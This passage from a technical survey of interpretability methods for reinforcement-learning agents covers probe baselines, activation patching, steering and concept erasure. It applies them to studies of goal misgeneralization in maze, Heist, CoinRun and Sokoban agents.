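- the next square in view that it would interact with

The probes trained on the agent's activations were highly accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Without this baseline, the probes' accuracy could have been mistaken for the discovery of the agent's goals. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations to steer the agent also did not make it pursue other goals.

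The study concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. This may be right, but the tie is weak evidence for it. An agent could have a unit that switches on when its goal is to make a pickaxe and that determines everything the agent does. If the agent pursues this goal exactly when it has enough wood and a crafting table nearby, a probe can predict the goal just as well from the observation as from the activations. Because of the tie, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence for such a unit, but the tie doesn't rule one out.

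Equal accuracy can also hide a difference in what the probes get right. Suppose each probe is right in 900 of 1,000 situations, but they make their mistakes in different ones. A probe given both the observation and the activations might be right in 950. Hewitt and colleagues propose testing for this with conditional probing:

performance(B and Z together) − performance(B alone)

where B is the baseline input. In ELMo's second layer, simple subtraction of the two separate scores gave 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the word itself, while conditional probing gave 0.20. The Craftax study did not include this test, and it would have been a useful addition. But even a result of zero would not rule out the imaginary pickaxe unit, because the observation already predicts everything the unit could tell the probe.

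The failed steering is also evidence against a simple goal representation, but it has a similar weakness. A probe may have learned to rely on cues copied from the observation, such as how much wood the agent has. Adding the probe's weight vector to the activations might then slightly change the agent's record of its wood without changing its goal.

The researcher had more success with the agent's weights. They retrained copies of the agent on 12 rewards, such as for killing cows or placing stone on water, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copies. The researcher suspects that these changes strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected. An agent that relies on such reflexes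 might have no separate goal signal for a probe to find, but the researcher considers the evidence inconclusive.

### When the observation baseline is a hard test

The Craftax agent received a symbolic description of the game, not an image. Symbolic inputs already separate the objects and quantities that matter, so a linear probe can decode a lot from them. A tie with the baseline is therefore not very surprising, and beating it would have been impressive.

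When the agent's input is pixels, the baseline is much easier to beat. A linear probe on the pixels gives each pixel's colour a fixed weight, so a yellow pixel in a given place counts the same whether it belongs to a coin or to the background, and the probe can't detect a coin's shape wherever it appears. Almost any network that detects shapes should therefore do better, including one that learned to detect coins only as part of the scenery. A fairer baseline is an untrained convolutional network, or one trained on the same images for another purpose.

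A baseline probe on the current observation is more informative when the fact is about the past. Suppose an agent saw a key ten steps ago and the key is no longer in view. If a probe on the agent's recurrent state can locate the key better than the baseline can, the agent's memory must carry information about the key. The baseline is still necessary because the current view may contain clues. For instance, if the agent always turns left after seeing a key on the left, its current location reveals where the key was.

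A second baseline, trained on the full history of observations, can show whether the fact is easier to extract from the agent's memory than from the observations themselves. An untrained recurrent network is also worth testing, since it can retain traces of earlier inputs without having learned to. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work on language models in which researchers recovered nearby words most easily from the activations of untrained recurrent networks.

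### How powerful should a probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available. A probe's average loss equals the true remaining uncertainty H(F | Z) plus an error that is never negative, so subtracting the loss from H(F) gives an estimate no higher than the true mutual information. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations containing the answer.

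Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show the limits of this approach. In 11 languages, they trained deep neural networks to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context. BERT did better in only five languages. In theory, its activations contain at least as much of this information as the word alone, but with limited data the probes trained on them sometimes did worse. Even these powerful probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and the paper recommends that future work focus on defining ease of extraction better.

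A network's next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can read any fact that a linear probe can. If only a nonlinear probe can read the fact, more computation is needed to extract it, and the probe's success doesn't show that the agent ever does that computation. Success with a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the agent registered the fact. A nonlinear probe is more useful for showing that the agent didn't register it, because a failure is less likely to be due to the probe's own limits.

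*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A more complicated probe then helps only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds. The resulting code length was stable across ten probe settings, unlike accuracy. But as Hewitt and colleagues note, researchers still have to choose which family of probes to consider.

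The gap between linear and nonlinear scores can also depend on how a researcher defines the probe's task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to navigate grids. They trained probes to take the model's activations and a square's x and y coordinates, and classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time and a small neural network 75.7 per cent. The neural network scored around 70 per cent or more at all grid sizes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

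However, the linear probe could not have succeeded even with a perfectly linear encoding. Its score for each type of square is

w·z + ux + vy + b

where z is the list of activations and w, u, v and b are learned. A different grid changes z, but that adds the same amount to the score of every square. The probe therefore cannot move the goal from one part of the map to another, even if z contains the goal's row and column as two plain numbers. When Arghal and colleagues instead probed for the distance to the goal, which doesn't require combining activations with coordinates, the two kinds of probe were much closer. The linear probe had the higher r², at 0.42 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.47 afterwards, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the neural network. But its predictions were off by slightly more on average: 3.40 steps against 3.16 before reasoning, and 3.13 against 2.67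 afterwards.

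## What beyond decodability shows that the agent registered a fact?

Even when a probe beats every baseline, the fact it decodes may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later layers, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020), for example, describes probes that reliably recovered sentence properties from language models that could not have used those properties for their task. To find out whether an agent uses a fact, researchers have to change the network's representation of the fact and see what the agent does.

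### What it would mean to register the cheese

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned three widely accepted criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests of whether a neural network's internal state represents something. These tests can be applied to the claim that a maze agent registered that the cheese is at the lower left.

The *information* criterion requires the agent's activations to vary with the location of the cheese. Showing this takes more than one maze, because the activations from one maze carry information about the cheese only if mazes with the cheese elsewhere produce different activations. The activations meet this criterion if a probe trained on them can locate the cheese in unseen mazes.

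The *use* criterion requires the agent's later computation to depend on that information. If someone removed only the information about the cheese's location from the activations, the agent's choices should change in a way that makes sense for an agent that lacks this information.

The *misrepresentation* criterion requires that the activations could be wrong. For example, when the cheese is at the upper right, the network might produce the activations that normally occur when it is at the lower left, and the agent would then go to the lower left. A network with no information about the cheese could not make this error.

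Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. Shea, a philosopher whose work Harding draws on, similarly describes representations as internal entities that have exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to perform a task.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes similar conditions but objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. A map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

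The objection matters when an agent's goal is in doubt. Harding tests whether a system uses information by checking whether removing it makes the system worse at its task. But if a maze agent registers where the cheese is and avoids it, removing that information would make the agent find the cheese more often and so increase its reward. It's therefore better to test whether behaviour changes in the way we'd expect if the agent used the information than whether reward falls.

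### Four ways to change a fact

In each method, the researcher runs the agent up to some layer, edits the activations there, and lets the remaining layers compute the action as usual. The observation stays the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit.

**Patching** replaces activations with those computed from another input:

1. Take a maze with the cheese at the lower left, and make a copy with the cheese at the upper right.
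2. Run the agent on the copy and save the activations of a few channels.
3. Run it on the original maze, but replace the activations of those channels with the saved ones.
4. Compare the action probabilities with those from the two unedited runs.

If later layers get the cheese's location from these channels, the agent should act as though the cheese were at the upper right. The patch must cover only part of the layer, because if all information passes through that layer and the agent has no memory, replacing every activation will always produce the action for the copy, whatever the layer encodes.

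**Steering** adds a direction found by a probe. If g is the list of activations and w is the probe's weights for "cheese at the upper right", the edit is

g′ = g + αw

where α sets its strength. Bush and colleagues used this method with α = 1 to change the planned routes in their Sokoban agent. The edit raises the probe's score for that class from w·g to w·g + α‖w‖². If w has length 2 and α is 1, the score rises by 4. A strong enough edit will therefore almost always make the probe report the new location, which is just arithmetic. What matters is whether the agent goes there.

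Researchers can also set activations by hand. If a channel is normally high only where the cheese is, they can lower it there and raise it somewhere else. The agent should then head for the new spot. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) often redirected a maze agent by changing just one activation, although they could not send it to every location in the maze.

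**Erasure** removes a fact without putting another in its place. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased facts from a language model and measured how its predictions changed. Their method trains a linear probe and removes the part of the activations that the probe reads. For a probe with a single list of weights w, this is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ is always 0, so this probe gives the same answer for every input. Another probe may still be able to decode the fact from what remains, so the researchers train a new one and repeat until no new probe is more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

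Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced *LEACE*, which does this in one step. They proved that linear probes trained with standard losses gain nothing from the activations exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the fact, and then undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a fact with two values.

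Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information behind. Suppose an activation is 0 when the cheese is on the left, and 1 or −1 with equal probability when it is on the right. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE would change nothing, but a later layer could still recover the cheese's side by squaring the activation.

If an agent uses the cheese's location, erasing that information should make its action probabilities at a given fork the same wherever the cheese is, but the agent should otherwise navigate normally. Walking into walls would suggest that the edit destroyed something else. Harding gives a similar example of a language model choosing between "is" and "are". If the model uses information about whether the subject is plural, erasing it should make the two words about equally likely. A switch to "was" would not be evidence that the model used that information.

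### Controls

Any large enough edit will disrupt a network, so researchers compare the edit they are testing with a random edit of the same size. Elazar and colleagues made this comparison with BERT, erasing linguistic properties from its last layer and measuring how often it still predicted the right word. Without any edit, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time because the word was visible in the input.

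| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with accuracy well above the 59.3 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common class, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT therefore doesn't seem to use the information after the layer where it was erased, though it may have used it earlier. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property affected performance.

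The random control can also overturn a result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for fine-grained parts of speech. The original method now removed 765 directions, and word prediction fell to 14.6 per cent. But BERT uses only 768 numbers for each word, and removing 765 random directions reduced word prediction even further, to 4.9 per cent. The first drop was therefore no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. LEACE removed just 45 directions and reduced word prediction to 71.0 per cent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0 per cent. This difference is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

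Allchin used the same kind of control for steering. Each edit changed the agent's activations to indicate a different state of the hidden machine, and the predicted action was the one that the machine's rules require in that state. In seven agents with extra training to predict the state, 32 to 68 per cent of the edits produced the predicted action, compared with 0 to 21 per cent of random edits of the same size. In five agents trained on another task by reward alone, the state was decodable, but the edits did no better than random ones in two agents, and at most 47 per cent of them produced the predicted action in the other three.

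In one of Bush and colleagues' tests, even random vectors of similar size got the Sokoban agent to take the intended detour about 30 per cent of the time. But random edits can also be too easy to beat as a baseline, because the network may hardly respond to a random direction. An equally large edit along the direction of some other decodable fact would be a tougher comparison.

Patching needs a different control, a second input in which the fact has the same value. Mini and colleagues patched the channels that seemed to track the cheese with activations from a second maze. The most probable action at a fork changed in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

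Researchers should also check that the edit doesn't change how the agent represents other facts. Harding proposes training probes for those facts, such as the positions of the walls and the agent, and confirming that the probes' predictions hardly change. The edit should also preserve the agent's general competence. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the Sokoban agent took the detour and still solved the level.

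After erasing a property, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained BERT's output layer to use them. For fine-grained parts of speech, word prediction accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent. For each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the erasure must have removed other useful information. This control is somewhat lenient, because the retraining can itself improve performance. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy reached 97.3 per cent, higher than before the erasure.

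### What can still go wrong

Edited activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, so strange behaviour after an edit might reveal little about how the network normally works. For example, setting a cheese channel high in a new place without lowering it at the old one makes the channel indicate two cheeses, which the network never encountered in training. Bush and colleagues found that steering worked less well when α was too large, and attributed this to activations leaving their normal range. Harding adds that the effects of an edit can compound over many later layers.

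Researchers can reduce this problem by using the smallest edit that changes the decoded fact, and by choosing α so that the probe's score stays within its range for real examples. Checking each activation separately can miss unrealistic combinations. If two activations are always both 0 or both 1, setting one to 0 and the other to 1 keeps each within its range but creates a combination that never occurs. Patching uses activations that the network produced, but it can still combine them with others in a new way. Harding also suggests measuring an edit's effect on the next layer, before it compounds. If an edited agent takes a sensible route around the walls to a new location, the edit is unlikely to have simply broken the agent.

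*An edit may also work through something other than the intended fact*. The same activations can carry several facts, and a probe's direction may mix them. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during the probe's training, the direction for "cheese" may be a direction for "corner". The best remedy is to train and test the probe on mazes where the cheese also appears elsewhere. Harding also proposes searching for an edit that changes one probe's prediction, with a penalty for changing the predictions of the others. If two facts always occurred together in the agent's own training, as the coin and the end wall did in CoinRun, there may be no definite answer about which one the network represents.

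Editing activations along a direction might also push the agent towards an action without changing the cheese location that the network represents. One test is to change that location to the lower left in a maze where the path there starts with a step to the right. The agent should step right if it uses the edited location, but try to go left if the edit only encourages leftward movement.

Steering can fail even when the agent uses a fact, because the network may encode that fact in more than one place. Suppose two activations both encode which side the cheese is on. If a probe puts all its weight on one and the next layer uses only the other, steering with the probe's direction would do nothing. Mini and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in their maze agent. Moving the cheese influenced the agent's route more than editing all eleven channels they had identified as tracking it, which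 suggests that the network also tracks the cheese elsewhere.

Harding recommends testing edits against several probes and describes dropout probing, which switches off a random part of the probe's input at each training step. The probe then has to use both copies of the fact, so an edit along its direction changes both. Belrose and colleagues erase the fact at every layer in turn, so that a copy in a later layer cannot restore it. These broader edits also risk more unintended damage, which makes the random controls more important. Even then, nonlinear copies may survive. If behaviour doesn't change after an edit, that is therefore much weaker evidence about whether the agent uses the fact than a well-controlled change would be.

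### When the decoded fact is wrong

Patching and steering deliberately make the activations misrepresent the environment. Researchers can also look for errors that occur naturally, with the advantage that the network produced those activations itself. Suppose a probe places the cheese at the upper right when it is at the lower left, and the agent is at a fork where the two locations call for different turns. If the agent turns towards the upper right, the network may have encoded the wrong location. If it turns towards the real cheese, the error is probably in the probe, or the agent relies on another copy of the location that the probe missed.

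This test needs many mazes where the probe gets the cheese's location wrong, and even a close match between the probe's mistakes and the agent's could be misleading. An agent that tends to go to the upper right corner would often agree with a probe that wrongly favours that corner, even if the cheese had no effect on where the agent went. It would help to compare the agent's choices in these mazes with its choices in similar mazes where the probe is right.

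A stronger test is to correct the mistake in the activations. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations so that probes identify the word as a noun, while leaving other facts unchanged, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The equivalent for a maze agent would be to edit its activations so that probes decode the cheese's true location, and see whether the agent turns around.

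Bush and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Sokoban levels that their agent normally failed because it blocked a corridor with a box. When they added directions representing a better plan to the agent's activations, it solved many of these levels. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan, but it isn't quite a test of misrepresentation. The probes were trained to predict what the agent would do, so a decoded plan to block the corridor was a correct prediction of a bad move. The edit gave the agent a better plan without correcting any false information about the board.

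## What do maze agents encode about the objects they seek or ignore?

The researchers who first demonstrated goal misgeneralization trained 15 versions of the maze agent in the examples above. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first version, anywhere in the top-right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 version, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, but at every step it receives a picture of the whole maze, including the cheese.

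This agent often reaches cheese that lies outside the training area. Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that area and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In the rest it often headed for the corner, sometimes when the cheese was only a few squares away, and in some mazes it went to neither.

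### When the agent goes for the cheese

To find out what separates these mazes, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to predict the agent's choice from three distances. The predictions were correct in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the agent gets the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The table shows how much accuracy the regression lost when each distance was left out.

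| Distance left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Steps from the fork to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the fork to the cheese | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most, which makes sense for an agent that only ever found cheese near that corner. The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is more surprising, because an agent that valued cheese less the longer it took to reach would respond to the number of steps rather than to a distance that ignores walls.

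The number of steps from the fork to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence that the number of steps matters is fairly strong. When the researchers lengthened the path in a maze but kept the straight-line distance the same, the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. The evidence that straight-line distance matters is weaker. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out of the regression did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also repeated the regression on 13 versions of the agent, with about 550 mazes each. More steps discouraged the agent in all 13, while a longer straight-line distance did so in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

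If the straight-line effect is real, whether the agent pursues the cheese depends partly on how close it looks in the image. Mini and colleagues describe this as pursuit activated by visual proximity. The agent can see the cheese at any distance, so the network may either encode distant cheese only weakly or encode its location well but give it less influence on the action. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these two explanations, but the activations offer some evidence.

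### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels while moving the cheese and found eleven that tracked it. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive at the cheese's location and negative elsewhere. The channels track the cheese even when it is well outside the 5×5 area where the agent found it in training.

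The researchers did not train a probe, so a probe cannot have worked out the location itself. But inspection by eye gives no accuracy score, and it can miss information spread over several channels. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at early layers of the same network one channel at a time. They found channels that responded to walls, paths and the area around the mouse, but none that singled out the cheese, and suggested that the network might ignore it at this stage. However, when they grouped the positions in the first layer by their values across all the channels, the cheese formed a separate group, which shows that the channels together did contain information about it.

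The main evidence that the network uses the eleven channels is the patching experiment from the previous section. Patching in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at a fork in 40 per cent of mazes.

A second measurement was less impressive. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
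|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

They acknowledge that these effects are weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. The average probably understates the channels' importance, because at most squares the agent isn't choosing between the cheese and the corner. Still, patching the cheese channels changed behaviour more than patching random ones did even when the cheese stayed put, which also suggests that the cheese channels carry more than its location.

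In 60 per cent of mazes, patching did not change the agent's most likely action. The agent tended to go to the patched cheese location when the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, but mostly carried on to the top right when they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right. It therefore disregards a patched cheese location in much the same places as it disregards real cheese. This suggests that later layers receive the location and give it less weight when it is far from the top-right corner.

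### Redirecting the agent with one activation

For the edit mentioned earlier, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and tried each square of the maze as a target. For a target t steps away, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path and took the t-th root:

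P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of the correct move at step i. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable. In 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to each of the eleven channels.

With a P of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), though it might still arrive by a less direct route. The edit raised P at every distance from the agent's usual path to the top-right corner, but targets far from that path remained hard to reach. The edit changed where the agent seemed to detect cheese, but the agent still preferred the corner.

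### Removing the cheese from the activations

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese. They called the difference the cheese vector, and subtracted it from the activations at every step the agent took. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. When they used random numbers of similar size instead, the agent became somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

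Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, though in a few mazes the effects differed. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to remove the signal for cheese in one approximate area. Probes of the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied also located the goal only approximately. They found 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal.

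Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. One member of the team suggested that the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal makes no difference. If the agent walks past the cheese in some mazes because the signal is too weak, strengthening it should have helped. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the agent fails to detect distant cheese, but it isn't conclusive, since the added activations may be outside the range that later layers can use.

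The researchers built a second vector from a maze they had altered so that a path led to the top-right corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the network seems to process the corner's attraction at least partly separately from the cheese.

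### An agent with several things to collect

Cheese is the only thing to collect in these mazes. In 2026, a researcher extended the work to Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects up to three keys to open locks on the way to a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The agent was a smaller network with five convolutional layers, trained for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels.

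The agent kept to this order even in a cross-shaped maze that had no locks and held a key or the gem in each arm. It went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time, although it could have walked straight to the gem.

The researcher trained linear probes to predict which object the agent had to collect next and which direction it should move. In the table, "conv" marks convolutional layers and "fc" marks the fully connected layers that follow them.

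| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The researcher concluded that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to get there. The middle rows fit this account, but the first and last need caution. In conv1a, the probe on the whole layer did no better than guessing, yet the researcher found single channels there that detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90 per cent accuracy. A probe with access to all the channels could have used those, so it may have failed to pick up information that the layer contains. The result for fc3 is also odd, because the network computes its action probabilities at this stage, so the direction it is about to take should be easy to decode.

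The high scores for the target also don't establish that the network has a separate signal for it. The keys are collected in a fixed order, so the ones still on screen reveal which is next. The target would therefore be easy to decode from any network that can tell the keys apart. An untrained network of the same design would be a useful comparison.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an extreme example of this problem. In one maze task, probes predicting how long it would take to reach a goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999, whether their input was a learned representation, the goal's raw coordinates or a random transformation of the goal. In a fixed maze, a goal's position determines that time, so a probe can predict it from any input that preserves the position.

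### Shared channels instead of cheese channels

The Heist researcher next looked for channels specific to particular objects. They recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze, and at each step swapped the object at the end for each of the other three. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. As the agent walked, the levels for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

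If the level of activity marks the target, shifting it should change what the agent pursues. The researcher tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in conv4a made the agent go for the green key instead of the blue one 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52 per cent of the time. In conv1a, the best offset sent it to the gem in 50 per cent of trials. The agent could therefore still find its way to objects it normally left for later.

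The researcher's explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. These activations rise towards zero as the agent collects each object. In one conv4a channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during an episode. Adding a positive number would therefore make the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The researcher admits that this doesn't explain why subtracting leads to the red key. In conv2a, *adding* 0.3 led to the red key in 75 per cent of trials, so the effect of an offset is hard to predict.

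In a better-controlled experiment, the researcher set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, even when the researcher shuffled the objects between arms, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas most successful edits to a single location needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The researcher warns that the offsets also push the network into unfamiliar states. These edits may therefore redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. The zeroing experiment is good evidence that the network uses the signal to choose its destination. Since shuffling the objects made no difference, the signal seems to encode where to go rather than which object is there.

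The researcher suggests that agents with several goals may share channels while agents with one goal have dedicated ones. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in how many layers they have and which game they play. It's also unclear how dedicated the cheese channels are. In a maze where cheese is the only small object on the path, a channel that responds to any such object would look just like a cheese channel. Replacing the cheese with a key would help settle this.

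The researcher also trained sparse autoencoders to see whether separate object signals were hidden in the shared channels. These autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. The features showed the same pattern of sharing, which supports the finding for this network, although most results come from a single checkpoint.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

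In 2020, the researchers who caught a CoinRun network mistaking a background shape for a coin had already linked object detectors to an agent's outputs. They measured how much each activation contributed to the value output V, which in CoinRun predicts the chance of completing the level. If a is the list of activations in a layer, the contribution of activation i is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

α scales all the activations together from zero to their actual values, and the integral averages how sensitive V is to activation i along the way. The contributions add up to V(a) − V(0), the total change in the prediction.

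The researchers grouped channels with similar contributions and looked at the images that activated each group most strongly. Some groups responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the predicted chance of success, and hazards usually lowered it.

These detectors also helped to explain some of the trained agent's failures, which occurred on about one level in 200. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The buzzsaw signal disappeared, and because the network had no memory, the agent kept drifting towards the blade until it was too late to avoid it. Such cases were picked by hand, so they don't show how often failures have this cause.

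For a stronger test, they edited the weights of the next layer so that a particular detector no longer affected it, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw signal | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
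| Without the signal for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw signal, the agent ran into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and was no worse at avoiding anything else. This is strong evidence that the network encoded the buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible did much more damage than removing the signal, so the network also had other ways to detect them.

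The researchers didn't run this test on the coin detector. The result would have been harder to interpret because the coin was always next to the end wall, so an agent that lost the coin signal could still reach the coin by running to the wall.

This same network, tested on the levels from the first moved-coin experiments, also ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. The coin generally no longer raised the value output there, and groups of channels chosen afresh from these levels did not separate coins from buzzsaws or coloured ground. A network can therefore appear to have a coin detector in training and still run past coins placed elsewhere.

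It isn't clear whether the detector responded less to coins away from the wall or responded as before while later layers gave it less weight. The altered levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, without the small squares that show the agent's speed, and this difference could have disrupted the network. A direct test would compare the original coin detector's response to coins beside the wall with its response to coins elsewhere in otherwise identical frames.

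Trinh and colleagues looked for information about the moved coin in the second-to-last layer of their own CoinRun agent. They trained an anomaly detector on the layer's activations from normal levels and used it to trigger requests for help when the activations looked unusual. They found no link between these requests and a coin in the middle of the level. But a version that used the raw image, where the coin was visible, did no better overall. An anomaly detector can miss a small object among larger differences, so a probe trained to find the coin would be a better test.

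### Agents that never go for the object

The 5×5 maze agent provides the strongest evidence that an agent can register an object and still pass it by, but it gets the cheese most of the time, so it has an obvious use for the cheese's location. The 1×1 and 2×2 agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 area at all, so Mini and colleagues left them out of their comparison. These agents are closer to the CoinRun agent, especially the 1×1 version, which was trained with the cheese always in the corner. Finding channels in their networks that also track the cheese would show that an agent can encode an object it never pursues. If no probe can find the cheese beyond the early layers, the network may discard information that training made redundant.

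The maze agents that Brown and Young trained would also be good subjects, because their training gives reasons to expect indifference to particular features. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some attraction to the first. When the two goals shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young predict these preferences with a few variables, updated according to what training rewards, but don't read those variables from the networks. An agent that is indifferent to red might therefore encode colour and give it no weight, or it might not distinguish red from black beyond its first few layers. Probing for colour in agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders could show which.

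## What can be read from agents that play Sokoban?

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and wins by pushing four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and a box at the mouth of a corridor can cut off everything behind it. Unlike a wrong turn in a maze, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to foresee the effects of a push many steps later.

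In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns the agent 1 immediately, but it may make the level impossible to complete, so the agent can't earn the 10.

### A network shaped like the board

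Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no built-in simulator or search procedure, so it has to learn any ability to plan from reward alone. Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solved more levels if they had to stand still for a few steps first, as we would expect if they used the time to plan.

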